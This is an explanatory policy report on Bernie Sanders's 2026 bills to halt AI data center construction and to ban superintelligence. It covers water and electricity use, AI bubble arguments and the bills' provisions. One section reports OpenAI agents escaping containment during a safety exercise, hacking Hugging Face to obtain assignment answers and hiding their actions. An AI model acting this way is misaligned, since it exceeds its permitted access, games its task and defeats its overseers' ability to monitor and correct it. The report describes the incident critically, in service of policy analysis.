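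The bill would also require the Commerce Department, from the day it became law, to block sales of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office says this would stop a global race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Few countries are likely to have laws that give towns a veto over data centers, share out AI companies' wealth and require union labour, so the export ban would probably cover close allies as well as China. The ban has no end date and would outlast the halt on American construction.

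Members of Congress could support a halt to data center construction without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone. Sanders's summary of the bill had mentioned products that threaten "the future of humanity". When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The legal text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) kept Sanders's wording. Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society, but one of her cosponsors, André Carson of Indiana, argued from the cost of groceries, gas and housing in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026).

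### How a halt would slow AI, and where it would leak

Companies train frontier models by running many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and they use similar chips to answer users' questions. All of these chips need buildings with enough power and cooling. If companies cannot add buildings, they have to divide a limited amount of computing between training new models and serving customers.

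Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. Their main forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, more than three times as much. They based the forecast on planned purchases of equipment, most of which will need new space, so a halt on construction that lasted until 2030 would prevent much of the increase.

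Halting data center construction would not stop AI progress, partly because companies could get more out of the sites they have. Smith and colleagues assumed that in 2030 the AI servers answering users' questions will run at about 20% of capacity on average, because demand fluctuates. Servers used for training run at about 80%. A company short of computing power could try to use the idle hours for training.

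The bill's effect also depends heavily on the word "upgrading", which it does not define. Smith and colleagues assumed that AI chips stay in service for about five years. If replacing a chip counts as an upgrade, the country's AI computing power would shrink each year as chips wore out. Otherwise, companies could keep adding computing power by putting faster chips in their existing buildings.

The bill also would not stop companies from using better algorithms to get more out of existing data centers. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the computing, the same buildings could train twice as many models. Companies could also build abroad. The export ban is meant to stop this, but it would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips or has already bought enough of them.

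A halt is also a blunt way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It would restrict computing for medical research as much as computing for a dangerous model, and it would set no limit on how capable a model may be. But it would be easy to enforce, because inspectors can see a building site, whereas a training run is visible only to people with access to the computers.

### The water use of one site

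Data centers use water mainly to carry away heat. In evaporative cooling, some of the water turns to vapour and takes the heat with it. The industry measures water efficiency as the litres a site uses per kilowatt-hour of electricity its computers use. Koomey explains in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* that some companies count all the water they withdraw, while others count only the water they consume, which does not return to the local system.

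If a data center's computers draw 100 megawatts day and night, they use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, which studies water, give a figure of about 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for AI data centers in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (2026).

2.4 million kilowatt-hours × 1.8 litres = 4.32 million litres, or about 1.14 million US gallons a day

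Water use depends heavily on how the site is cooled. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated averages for five of the largest operators from their sustainability reports, and the highest was below 1.8.

| Litres per kilowatt-hour | Where the figure comes from | Gallons a day for 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest of five large operators, 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 63,000 |
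| 0.36 | Average for all US data centers, 2023 (Cooley and Shimabuku) | 228,000 |
| 1.36 | Highest of the five operators, 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 862,000 |
| 1.8 | Estimate for AI data centers (Cooley and Shimabuku) | 1,141,000 |

Network World's *Why do data centers need so much water?* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 530,000 gallons a day for a typical 100-megawatt site, which is in the middle of this range.

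Even the highest figure, 1.14 million gallons a day, is a tiny share of national consumption. Americans consume about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day, roughly 116,000 times as much. But it can be a large amount for a town. Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, had 650,000 gallons a day set aside for new industrial users in March 2026, according to Han and colleagues. A site using 1.14 million gallons a day would need nearly twice that.

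A site with the national average efficiency could need about 1.8 million gallons of water on its peak day, far more than Norwalk could spare, even though its average consumption of 228,000 gallons a day would seem to fit. Data centers consume only about three quarters of the water they withdraw, so the city would have to supply about 304,000 gallons on an average day. It would also have to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when data centers need the most cooling. Han and colleagues found that a data center's peak-day water use is often six times its average.

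Han and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of water capacity at its peak, and more in hot climates. In 2006, when the Environmental Protection Agency last surveyed spare treatment capacity, the average community water system had 720,000 gallons a day to spare. Han and colleagues think capacity is now about as tight or tighter, because utilities usually expand only as their populations grow. In Newton County, Georgia, a planned data center asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water".

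### The dispute over water

Andy Masley is the best-known critic of complaints about data centers' water use. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, called him the most influential debunker of data center myths when it published an interview with him (Bateman and Masley, 2026). In the interview, he explained how a bestselling book had overestimated AI's water use a thousandfold. Masley calls water a "fake problem" in *The AI water issue is fake*. By his figures, which Willison (2025) reproduced, all American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, about 0.2% of national consumption, and most of that supported the ordinary internet. He agrees that individual sites need careful planning, and he calls the problems with electricity "very real".

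Masley is right that data centers use a small share of the nation's water. Even a higher estimate of 449 million gallons a day, in The Next Web's *Kevin O'Leary says data centres use less water than golf courses*, would be only about 0.3% of freshwater consumption. But that total includes irrigation. Han and colleagues compare data centers with public water systems, which supply most data centers as well as homes. They estimate that data centers could account for 4 to 7% of those systems' consumption in 2030 if efficiency stays at its 2024 level, or about half that if it improves quickly. Both findings can be right, because farms use much of the nation's water but mostly do not get it from public systems.

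Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two thirds of the data centers built or begun since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply. Companies seem to choose sites for power, land and tax breaks, with little thought to water. One data center in Iowa consumed a billion gallons in 2024, enough to supply all the state's homes for five days, according to Truthout's *Data centers consume massive amounts of water*.

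In November 2025 the co-chairs of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote that data centers use less water than golf courses. This is true for now. The Next Web puts golf at 2.08 billion gallons a day, more than four times its figure for data centers, but says data centers could overtake golf by 2028 on current projections. Neither figure matters much to a town deciding on a data center, which needs to compare the water the data center would use with the water used by whatever it would replace.

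Industry representatives have also told California legislators that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, a claim based on a study of Virginia alone. Cooley and Shimabuku checked the claim against reported figures for 65 sites and found that 91% withdrew more. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as a large office building. Their office figures date from 2012, and the comparison may not hold for smaller sites because most of the 65 sites belong to Google and Microsoft.

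Data centers also use water indirectly, through the power plants that supply them. Most gas and nuclear plants need a lot of water for cooling. Cooley and Shimabuku report that this indirect use is 2.4 to 12 times a data center's direct use. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) uses the top of that range. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports an estimate by Harvard researchers that power generation accounts for about three quarters of the water use of 472 large American data centers, or three times their direct use.

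Multiplying the national average of 0.36 litres by 12 gives about 4.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. For a 100-megawatt site, that is about 2.7 million gallons a day, more than double the highest figure for cooling. Adding this to the demand on the town's wells would be misleading, because the power plant may be hundreds of miles away and most of the water it uses is not drinking water. The plant's water use does matter for nearby rivers and farms. Wind and solar power use very little water, so the total depends on what supplies the grid.

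Companies can avoid evaporative cooling by using fans and chillers, but these need more electricity. One large company told Louisiana that evaporative cooling would reduce its electricity demand there by 25 to 35% in summer, when the grid is under most strain. So a rule that forced data centers to save water could raise electricity demand, and therefore water use at power plants. ITIF is more hopeful about new cooling systems that need little or no water.

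Seven of the twenty largest operators do not publish their water efficiency, according to Koomey's study, which Amazon funded. S. 4214 would help by requiring the Energy Department to publish each site's water use every quarter. Those totals would still not show how much water a site uses on its peak day, which determines whether a town needs bigger pipes.

Water use is a good reason for towns to demand figures on peak demand and make developers pay for new pipes, but a weak one for a national halt on construction. A halt would block a new site with dry cooling in a rainy state while the existing desert sites that use the most water kept running.

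### Household electricity bills

The complaint about electricity matters more nationally. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030 (range 9.5 to 15.3%). In their main forecast, data centers account for a third of the growth in demand over those six years. In North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy expects data centers and other large users to account for more than 80% of new demand (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*).

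Higher demand from data centers can raise household bills because utilities may have to buy power from more expensive plants. Utilities may also build power lines and substations for a data center and, if regulators allow it, spread the cost over all their customers. But a large new customer can lower other customers' bills if it pays more towards the grid than it costs to serve. Whether household bills rise depends on local rates and the grid's spare capacity.

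Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, cites a Bloomberg analysis that found power costs had risen 267% over five years in some areas with especially high concentrations of data centers. This is evidence that local costs can rise sharply, but it does not describe the typical household. Household bills also include charges for wires and maintenance, so they may have risen by much less. The figure does not separate the effect of data centers from that of fuel prices or old plants closing.

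A halt would stop new data centers from adding to demand but would not reduce demand from existing ones. It could raise some electricity bills if a utility had already built lines for a site that never opened and charged its remaining customers for them.

Politicians have also tried to protect households without halting construction. In March 2026 technology companies promised the White House that they would build or buy new power for their data centers and pay for grid upgrades, Daly reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Critics told reporters that nobody could enforce the promise. In September one Senate Democrat blocked a House bill on the same subject because he thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a much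 broader energy bill with a clause that would make AI companies and developers cover these costs. The clause would make data centers more expensive, but anyone with enough money could still build them.

### Replies from the industry, conservatives and Ro Khanna

Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", would make the country less competitive and would disrupt daily life. A long halt could plausibly lead to rationing, since the power test in S. 4214 would also cover large sites that run no AI. This would not happen immediately, because existing sites would keep running.

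The economist Matt Hasan made a narrower objection in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He agreed that AI companies should not pass the cost of their power on to households, but called a national halt "blunt" and costly. He would instead charge developers for the extra power and grid capacity they need. His argument is strong if the problem is electricity bills, but it does not address Sanders's main reason for the halt, which is to give Congress time before AI changes too much. Developers who paid their full costs could build just as fast.

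Conservatives compared Sanders with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The day after his video, a writer at Hot Air (2025), a conservative website, wrote that socialists were "sort of naturally becoming Luddites". But the writer thought Sanders had "a legitimate point" about jobs, because Musk and Bill Gates were predicting the same thing, and mainly objected that China would not stop as well. On X, Musk called "takers like Bernie" cowards who lack any sense of adventure. Three months later the bill quoted Musk's remark that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.

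Sanders's ally Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, offered the most developed alternative. He appeared with Sanders at Stanford University in February 2026 and shared his worries about billionaires, but he wanted to "steer" AI rather than impose a moratorium, as Gambino reported in *Slow this thing down*. Khanna proposed a "Singapore model" for data centers that would emphasise renewable energy and efficient use of water, along with seven principles to stop a few owners from capturing the wealth that AI creates.

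Khanna's plan suits the local complaints better than a halt does. It would allow a solar-powered site that uses little water and could reject one that would deplete a dry county's water. Towns also would not have to wait for Congress to settle every other argument about AI. But the plan offers nothing to someone who wants delay for its own sake, because a company could still train a dangerous model in a building that runs on solar power and recycled water. The plan can replace the moratorium only if the problem with data centers is how companies build them rather than what they do inside.

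The bill may also have been useful as a threat. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the White House was taking a risk by offering only light federal rules. He told the Washington Post that "plan B is Bernie at the moment" if those rules failed to pass.

That threat was still weak at the end of 2026. S. 4214 was in the Senate Commerce Committee with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 15 sponsors for the House version, all Democrats, and that bill had not left committee either. After the midterms, Josh Hawley also called for a national moratorium, and Sanders wrote that there were "no more excuses" and that Democrats must deliver one. Hasan warned against confusing a coalition that wants accountability with one "prepared to halt construction nationally". Seventy-three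 senators had just voted for a bill that would make data centers cover their own costs.

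## Calling AI a financial bubble while warning that it is too powerful

Ocasio-Cortez told a House hearing that AI was "a massive economic bubble" four months before she joined Sen. Bernie Sanders in proposing a halt to data centers. Common Dreams reported that she warned of "2008-style threats to economic stability" and opposed a public rescue of AI companies. In a bubble, investors pay much more for an asset than it can earn, often because they expect to sell it for even more. Prices collapse when too few new buyers appear. Yet Sanders's office described the March 2026 bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The two positions seem to contradict each other, because an overhyped technology could hardly replace most workers or escape human control.

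Other Democrats warned of a bubble within days of her. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, to study a possible collapse, according to Punchbowl's *House Dems prep AI warning to FSOC* (2025). Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. He worried that AI companies make up such a large share of the main index funds that a crash could devastate retirement savings, according to his office's *Congressman Subramanyam Calls For Investigation* (2025).

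### Revenue, circular deals and debt

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, made the most detailed case. In a January letter to Sam Altman, Warren (2026) wrote that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years, or $175 billion a year. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $20 billion. She calculated that OpenAI could fall $300 billion short even if it met its own forecasts:

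$100 billion (2028) + 5 × $200 billion (2029 to 2033) = $1.1 trillion, against commitments of $1.4 trillion

This calculation leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2026 and 2027, which would shrink the gap to $210 billion. But it also assumes that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on computing, when the company has to pay its staff too.

Warren also objected to circular deals, in which companies finance their own customers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI over time, and OpenAI agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Both companies can do well if the AI company later finds customers, but otherwise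 the chip maker loses both a large buyer and the value of its investment.

Much of the debt does not appear in OpenAI's own accounts. According to Warren, partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has a similar concern about the whole industry. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports his projection of $10.3 trillion in investment from 2025 to 2032. According to Columbia Business School, he worries that data center builders increasingly rely on outside investors and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), which spreads the risk through the financial system.

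In April, Warren compared the AI industry with mortgage lenders before 2008. She said the industry had earned $20 billion in 2025 and would need about $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its costs (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event*, 2026). The $20 billion figure may be too low, because in January she had given the same amount as the annualised revenue of OpenAI alone. She called for tighter financial rules, a new digital regulator and an end to bailouts, none of which would limit how capable an AI model may be.

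### The backstop dispute

Fear of a public rescue grew after an interview on 5 November 2025 with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. She suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data center chips. She replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

A backstop here is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. It can lower the borrower's interest rate even if the government never has to pay. If a guarantee cut the rate on a $10 billion loan from 9% to 5%, the borrower would save $400 million a year, and taxpayers would carry the risk of default.

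Friar retracted the remark within a day, according to Quartz. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and "if one fails, others will take its place". Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. On 18 November Warren wrote to the White House, asking it not to prop up AI companies with taxpayers' money. When FedScoop asked OpenAI about her letter, a spokesperson pointed to Altman's post.

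OpenAI had asked for public support in a letter to the White House on 27 October. It wanted a 35% tax credit extended to AI data centers, and it suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturing, including the grid equipment that data centers need. These were subsidies, which a company receives whether or not it is in trouble, rather than a rescue. Friar's idea was closer to a rescue, since taxpayers would have had to pay if a borrower failed. Warren went beyond this evidence in April when she said that AI companies had lobbied for guarantees "to cover themselves if things go south".

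### Which claims conflict

Several writers noticed the tension in 2026. McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, avoided it by arguing in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* that the financial bubble is real and that rogue technology will not kill anyone. In *This is why your AI skepticism is valid*, a pseudonymous former tech worker, Ohh that’s RICH (2026), found it suspicious that so many people were warning about AI just as it was failing to pay off, and asked whether the industry was preparing an excuse. The timing alone is weak evidence of that. Ansari (2026), in *Why Anthropic’s Public Debut Could Be a Reality Check*, asked whether AI could transform the world while investors overpaid for it.

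AI could be both a financial bubble and too powerful, because a bubble is about the price of an investment, while the danger of AI depends on what it can do. Some other pairs of claims are harder to reconcile.

| One claim | Another claim | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not work | AI will soon take most jobs | Yes. Employers might lay people off because of hype, but would have to rehire if the work did not get done |
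| AI models will soon stop improving | AI may soon escape human control | Mostly. Models would need to be nearly capable enough already |
| Investors have overpaid for AI companies | AI is dangerous | No |
| Competition will make AI too cheap for its developers to repay their debts | AI will take many jobs | No. Cheap AI makes it more attractive to replace workers |
| AI may disappoint | AI may become uncontrollable | No. Someone could give the first a 60% chance and the second a 10% chance |

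Even the compatible claims can make each other less likely. If AI companies did earn $2 trillion a year, much of it would probably come from employers who paid for AI instead of labour. So the more work AI takes over, the more likely investors are to recover their money. A politician can consistently warn of mass job losses if AI succeeds and a crash if it fails, but predicting both at once would require an explanation such as falling AI prices.

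Earlier booms show that a technology can change the economy after ruining its investors. The economics writer Noah Smith draws a comparison with the railway and telecom booms (Asia Times, 2025). Railway companies built faster than demand grew, and the boom ended in the crash of 1873. Telecom companies invested $120 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of US output, and their boom also ended in a crash. *Financed Like Utilities*, a Substack essay, puts the losses from the telecom bust at about $2 trillion. Smith argues that the builders were early rather than wrong, because people eventually used the tracks and cables. Someone in 2000 could have correctly said both that telecom shares were overpriced and that the internet would upend shops and newspapers.

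The opposite mistake is to treat hype as proof that a technology is useless. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would seem no greater than the fax machine's (Noah Smith, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, 2026). Internet shares crashed in 2000, but his prediction was still wrong.

A data center can outlast the company that built it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one that then earns $500 million a year after running costs, a return of 5%. That is too little to repay its lenders, so the company goes bankrupt. A new owner buys the site for $4 billion and earns 12.5%. The computers can still run the same models, and the new owner can afford to charge less.

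AI chips stay in service for only about five years, whereas cables and railway tracks last for decades. A long slump in AI would therefore leave much less usable equipment behind, and developers that depend on new investment would have to train smaller models or wait. A deep crash could delay superintelligence even if the technology were sound.

### Spending, revenue and share prices in late 2026

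By November 2026 the United States was spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). That is about 2.5% of the country's output, roughly twice the share that telecom investment had reached in 2000. In her April speech, Warren had cited unnamed analysts who thought the AI bubble was 17 times the size of the dot-com boom, but they must have been using a different measure.

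Furman, an economist who advised Barack Obama, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much this spending had added to US output. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of output, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count as US output. The building boom had therefore raised output by only about 0.3%. The rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brought the total gain to about 0.6%.

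Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which he describes as "nothing resembling a recession". His estimate weakens the comparison with 2008 but does not refute it, and he notes that it comes from just one model. He simulated a fall in spending and share prices, whereas Warren fears that hidden debts would also damage lenders, who would then cut off credit to businesses unrelated to AI.

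AI companies' revenue grew quickly but unevenly in 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, two and a half times the figure in Warren's January letter. But it had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion in cash during the year. Forlini partly blames the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, but also describes growing competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, so OpenAI's trouble does not show that customers have stopped wanting AI.

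Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is a rate of $68 billion a year. Together, the two companies were earning at a rate of about $118 billion a year, or 6% of the $2 trillion that Warren said the industry would need. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the industry's total is higher. For these two to reach $2 trillion on their own, their revenue would have to slightly more than double every year until 2030.

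Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares, sold at $83 each, rose to $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, according to Kitson (2026) in *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*. By 4 December they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. These swings suggest that investors disagree widely about what the company is worth, but they do not show that the price is too high.

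*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for potential investors warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who took the warning seriously could still buy the shares if they thought profits were likely enough.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve researchers (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found little support for either extreme. It reported that AI developers had grown extremely fast and that more people and firms were using their products, which is hard to explain if AI does not work. But most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs and productivity were still small. Most of the analysis was finished in June, so the paper may miss later changes.

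### Who makes which argument

Ocasio-Cortez makes both arguments. They are compatible because her bubble warning was about the damage a crash could do, not whether AI works. Warren mainly makes the financial argument. In a January letter, she asked what OpenAI would do if its models stopped improving, but in April she said she could not predict the technology's future.

Sanders bases his case mainly on AI's power. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that the world was at the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026). He seems to have left the bubble argument to others, and it would undermine his plan for a public wealth fund. If AI shares lost half their value, the fund's yearly payment to each American would also fall by half, to about $515. A government that owned half of each large AI company, and had promised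 everyone a share of the gains, would also be under pressure to rescue those companies.

The bubble argument persisted as AI improved. In October 2026, Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) described investors moving money to protect themselves from a crash. In November, Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said, "It's already a bubble" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, disagreed and thought that money would not be what derailed AI. But the claim that AI does not work became harder to defend. Landymore describes business customers who limited spending on expensive AI tools or switched to cheaper Chinese models, which suggests that they still found AI useful.

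Both warnings can support slower construction, since it would mean less borrowing and less computing power. But a sudden halt could help cause the crash that Ocasio-Cortez warned about, because builders with half-finished sites would still owe their lenders. Owners of finished sites might gain, because nobody could build competing ones. Limits on borrowing would be less abrupt, but they would not slow a company that could pay for its data centers out of profits.

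## The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would restrict AI models rather than data centers. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced models until a new federal department had written safety rules. His partner in the House was Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026).

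Sanders first released only a press statement and a short summary of the bill, though the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that he had introduced it that day. He and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, and it became S. 5493 in the Senate.

### From buildings to models

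The March data center bill set no limit on how capable a model could be, but by August Sanders was demanding a pause on advanced AI development itself.

The July break-in at Hugging Face gave Sanders a concrete case. Walker reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Within days Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, whereas Sanders wanted to stop companies from building them.

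His office's statement of 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, added that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and quoted messages that the agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". Language models learn to write from human text, which includes a lot of fiction about rebellious machines, so a dramatic message is weak evidence of a motive. The agents' actions are better evidence. They broke the limits on them in order to finish a task, much as the argument about instrumental convergence predicts. Finishing the task seems to have been their only aim, though, and they could do damage without wanting power.

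### What the bill contains

The bill would ban building or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. One is based on how a system's abilities compare with people's, and the other on what the system could do to people. Sanders and Casar changed the wording of both definitions between their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the bill they released on 23 September. Stan (2026) describes the bill in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

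| Provision | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, by ability | Matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Superintelligence, by danger | Could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by toppling or weakening the American government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
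| Lesser warning signs | A new agency supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six listed traits |
| Systems to pause | "Advanced AI", with no threshold | Systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations |

The bill's new wording on ability is narrower than the summary's. A model that equalled people at every task but beat them at none would count as superintelligence only under the summary. Both versions still set a much lower bar than the usual idea of superintelligence, which is a system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. The bill would ban a model slightly better than people at 51% of tasks.

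Whether a system could disempower humanity depends on the world as well as the system. The same model might be able to cripple a country with poor computer security but fail against one with good security. Nobody can test this ability by letting a model try, so officials would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

The bill lists the six traits in a separate clause that covers systems short of superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three more: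 a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

This clause covers use inside a company as well as sales to the public, whereas the approval rule in the data center bill applied only to releases. Under the new bill, OpenAI would have broken the law by developing agents that could hack their way out, even before those agents attacked anyone.

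The pause would apply to models above the same threshold of 10^25 operations that Sanders had used in his wealth fund bill. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The number of operations is easier to check than intelligence, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do, because better algorithms could let a company build a more capable model while staying under the threshold.

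The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend largely on the president, who nominates the heads of departments. A president could shorten the pause by quickly filling posts with people who favoured light rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after George W. Bush signed the law that created it in November 2002, but it did so mostly by taking over existing agencies, and there are far fewer for an AI department to take over.

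After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. A board of experts would provide technical advice. The department would also monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. Destroying one would be feasible while it was still on its developer's computers, but much harder if it had copied itself elsewhere.

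People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, prosecutors would need to prove only recklessness, not intent. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Suppose an engineer's own tests suggest that the next model may be able to automate AI research, and the engineer still trains it. If the model has that ability, the engineer could be guilty without having wanted it.

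Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Future of Life Institute's statement set conditions for lifting its ban. Under the bill, a developer who could prove that a superintelligence was safe would still have to persuade Congress to change the law.

### Whether the ban already covers models on sale

The phrase "human cognitive performance" could refer to an average adult, a trained specialist or the best person alive, and the choice makes a large difference. Imagine that a court picked 100 tasks and compared one model with two groups of people:

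| Compared with | Model does better | Model does equally well | Model does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 70 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Specialists in each task | 30 tasks | 25 tasks | 45 tasks |

Under the bill's definition, this model would count as superintelligence if compared with average adults (70 of 100 tasks) but not with specialists (30 of 100). Under the summary's definition, it would probably qualify either way, because it matches or exceeds even the specialists at 55 tasks. The choice of tasks matters just as much, since exams and programming problems would favour the model and long projects with unclear goals would favour people.

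Some people who work on AI already describe current models in terms close to the bill's. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that roughly equals human reasoning. In November the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that frontier models can make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. He uses "super intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts "along multiple dimensions".

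Even so, Hammond's definition is easier to meet than the bill's, since "multiple" dimensions need not be most of them. He wrote that such agents "may soon" surpass people in every cognitive domain, which implies that they had not done so yet. Brockman's claim was about equalling people, while the bill's definition requires exceeding them. American courts also interpret a criminal law in the defendant's favour if it remains truly ambiguous, which would give defence lawyers a good argument. A court would probably hesitate to imprison someone for selling a chatbot that beat average adults on a list of tests.

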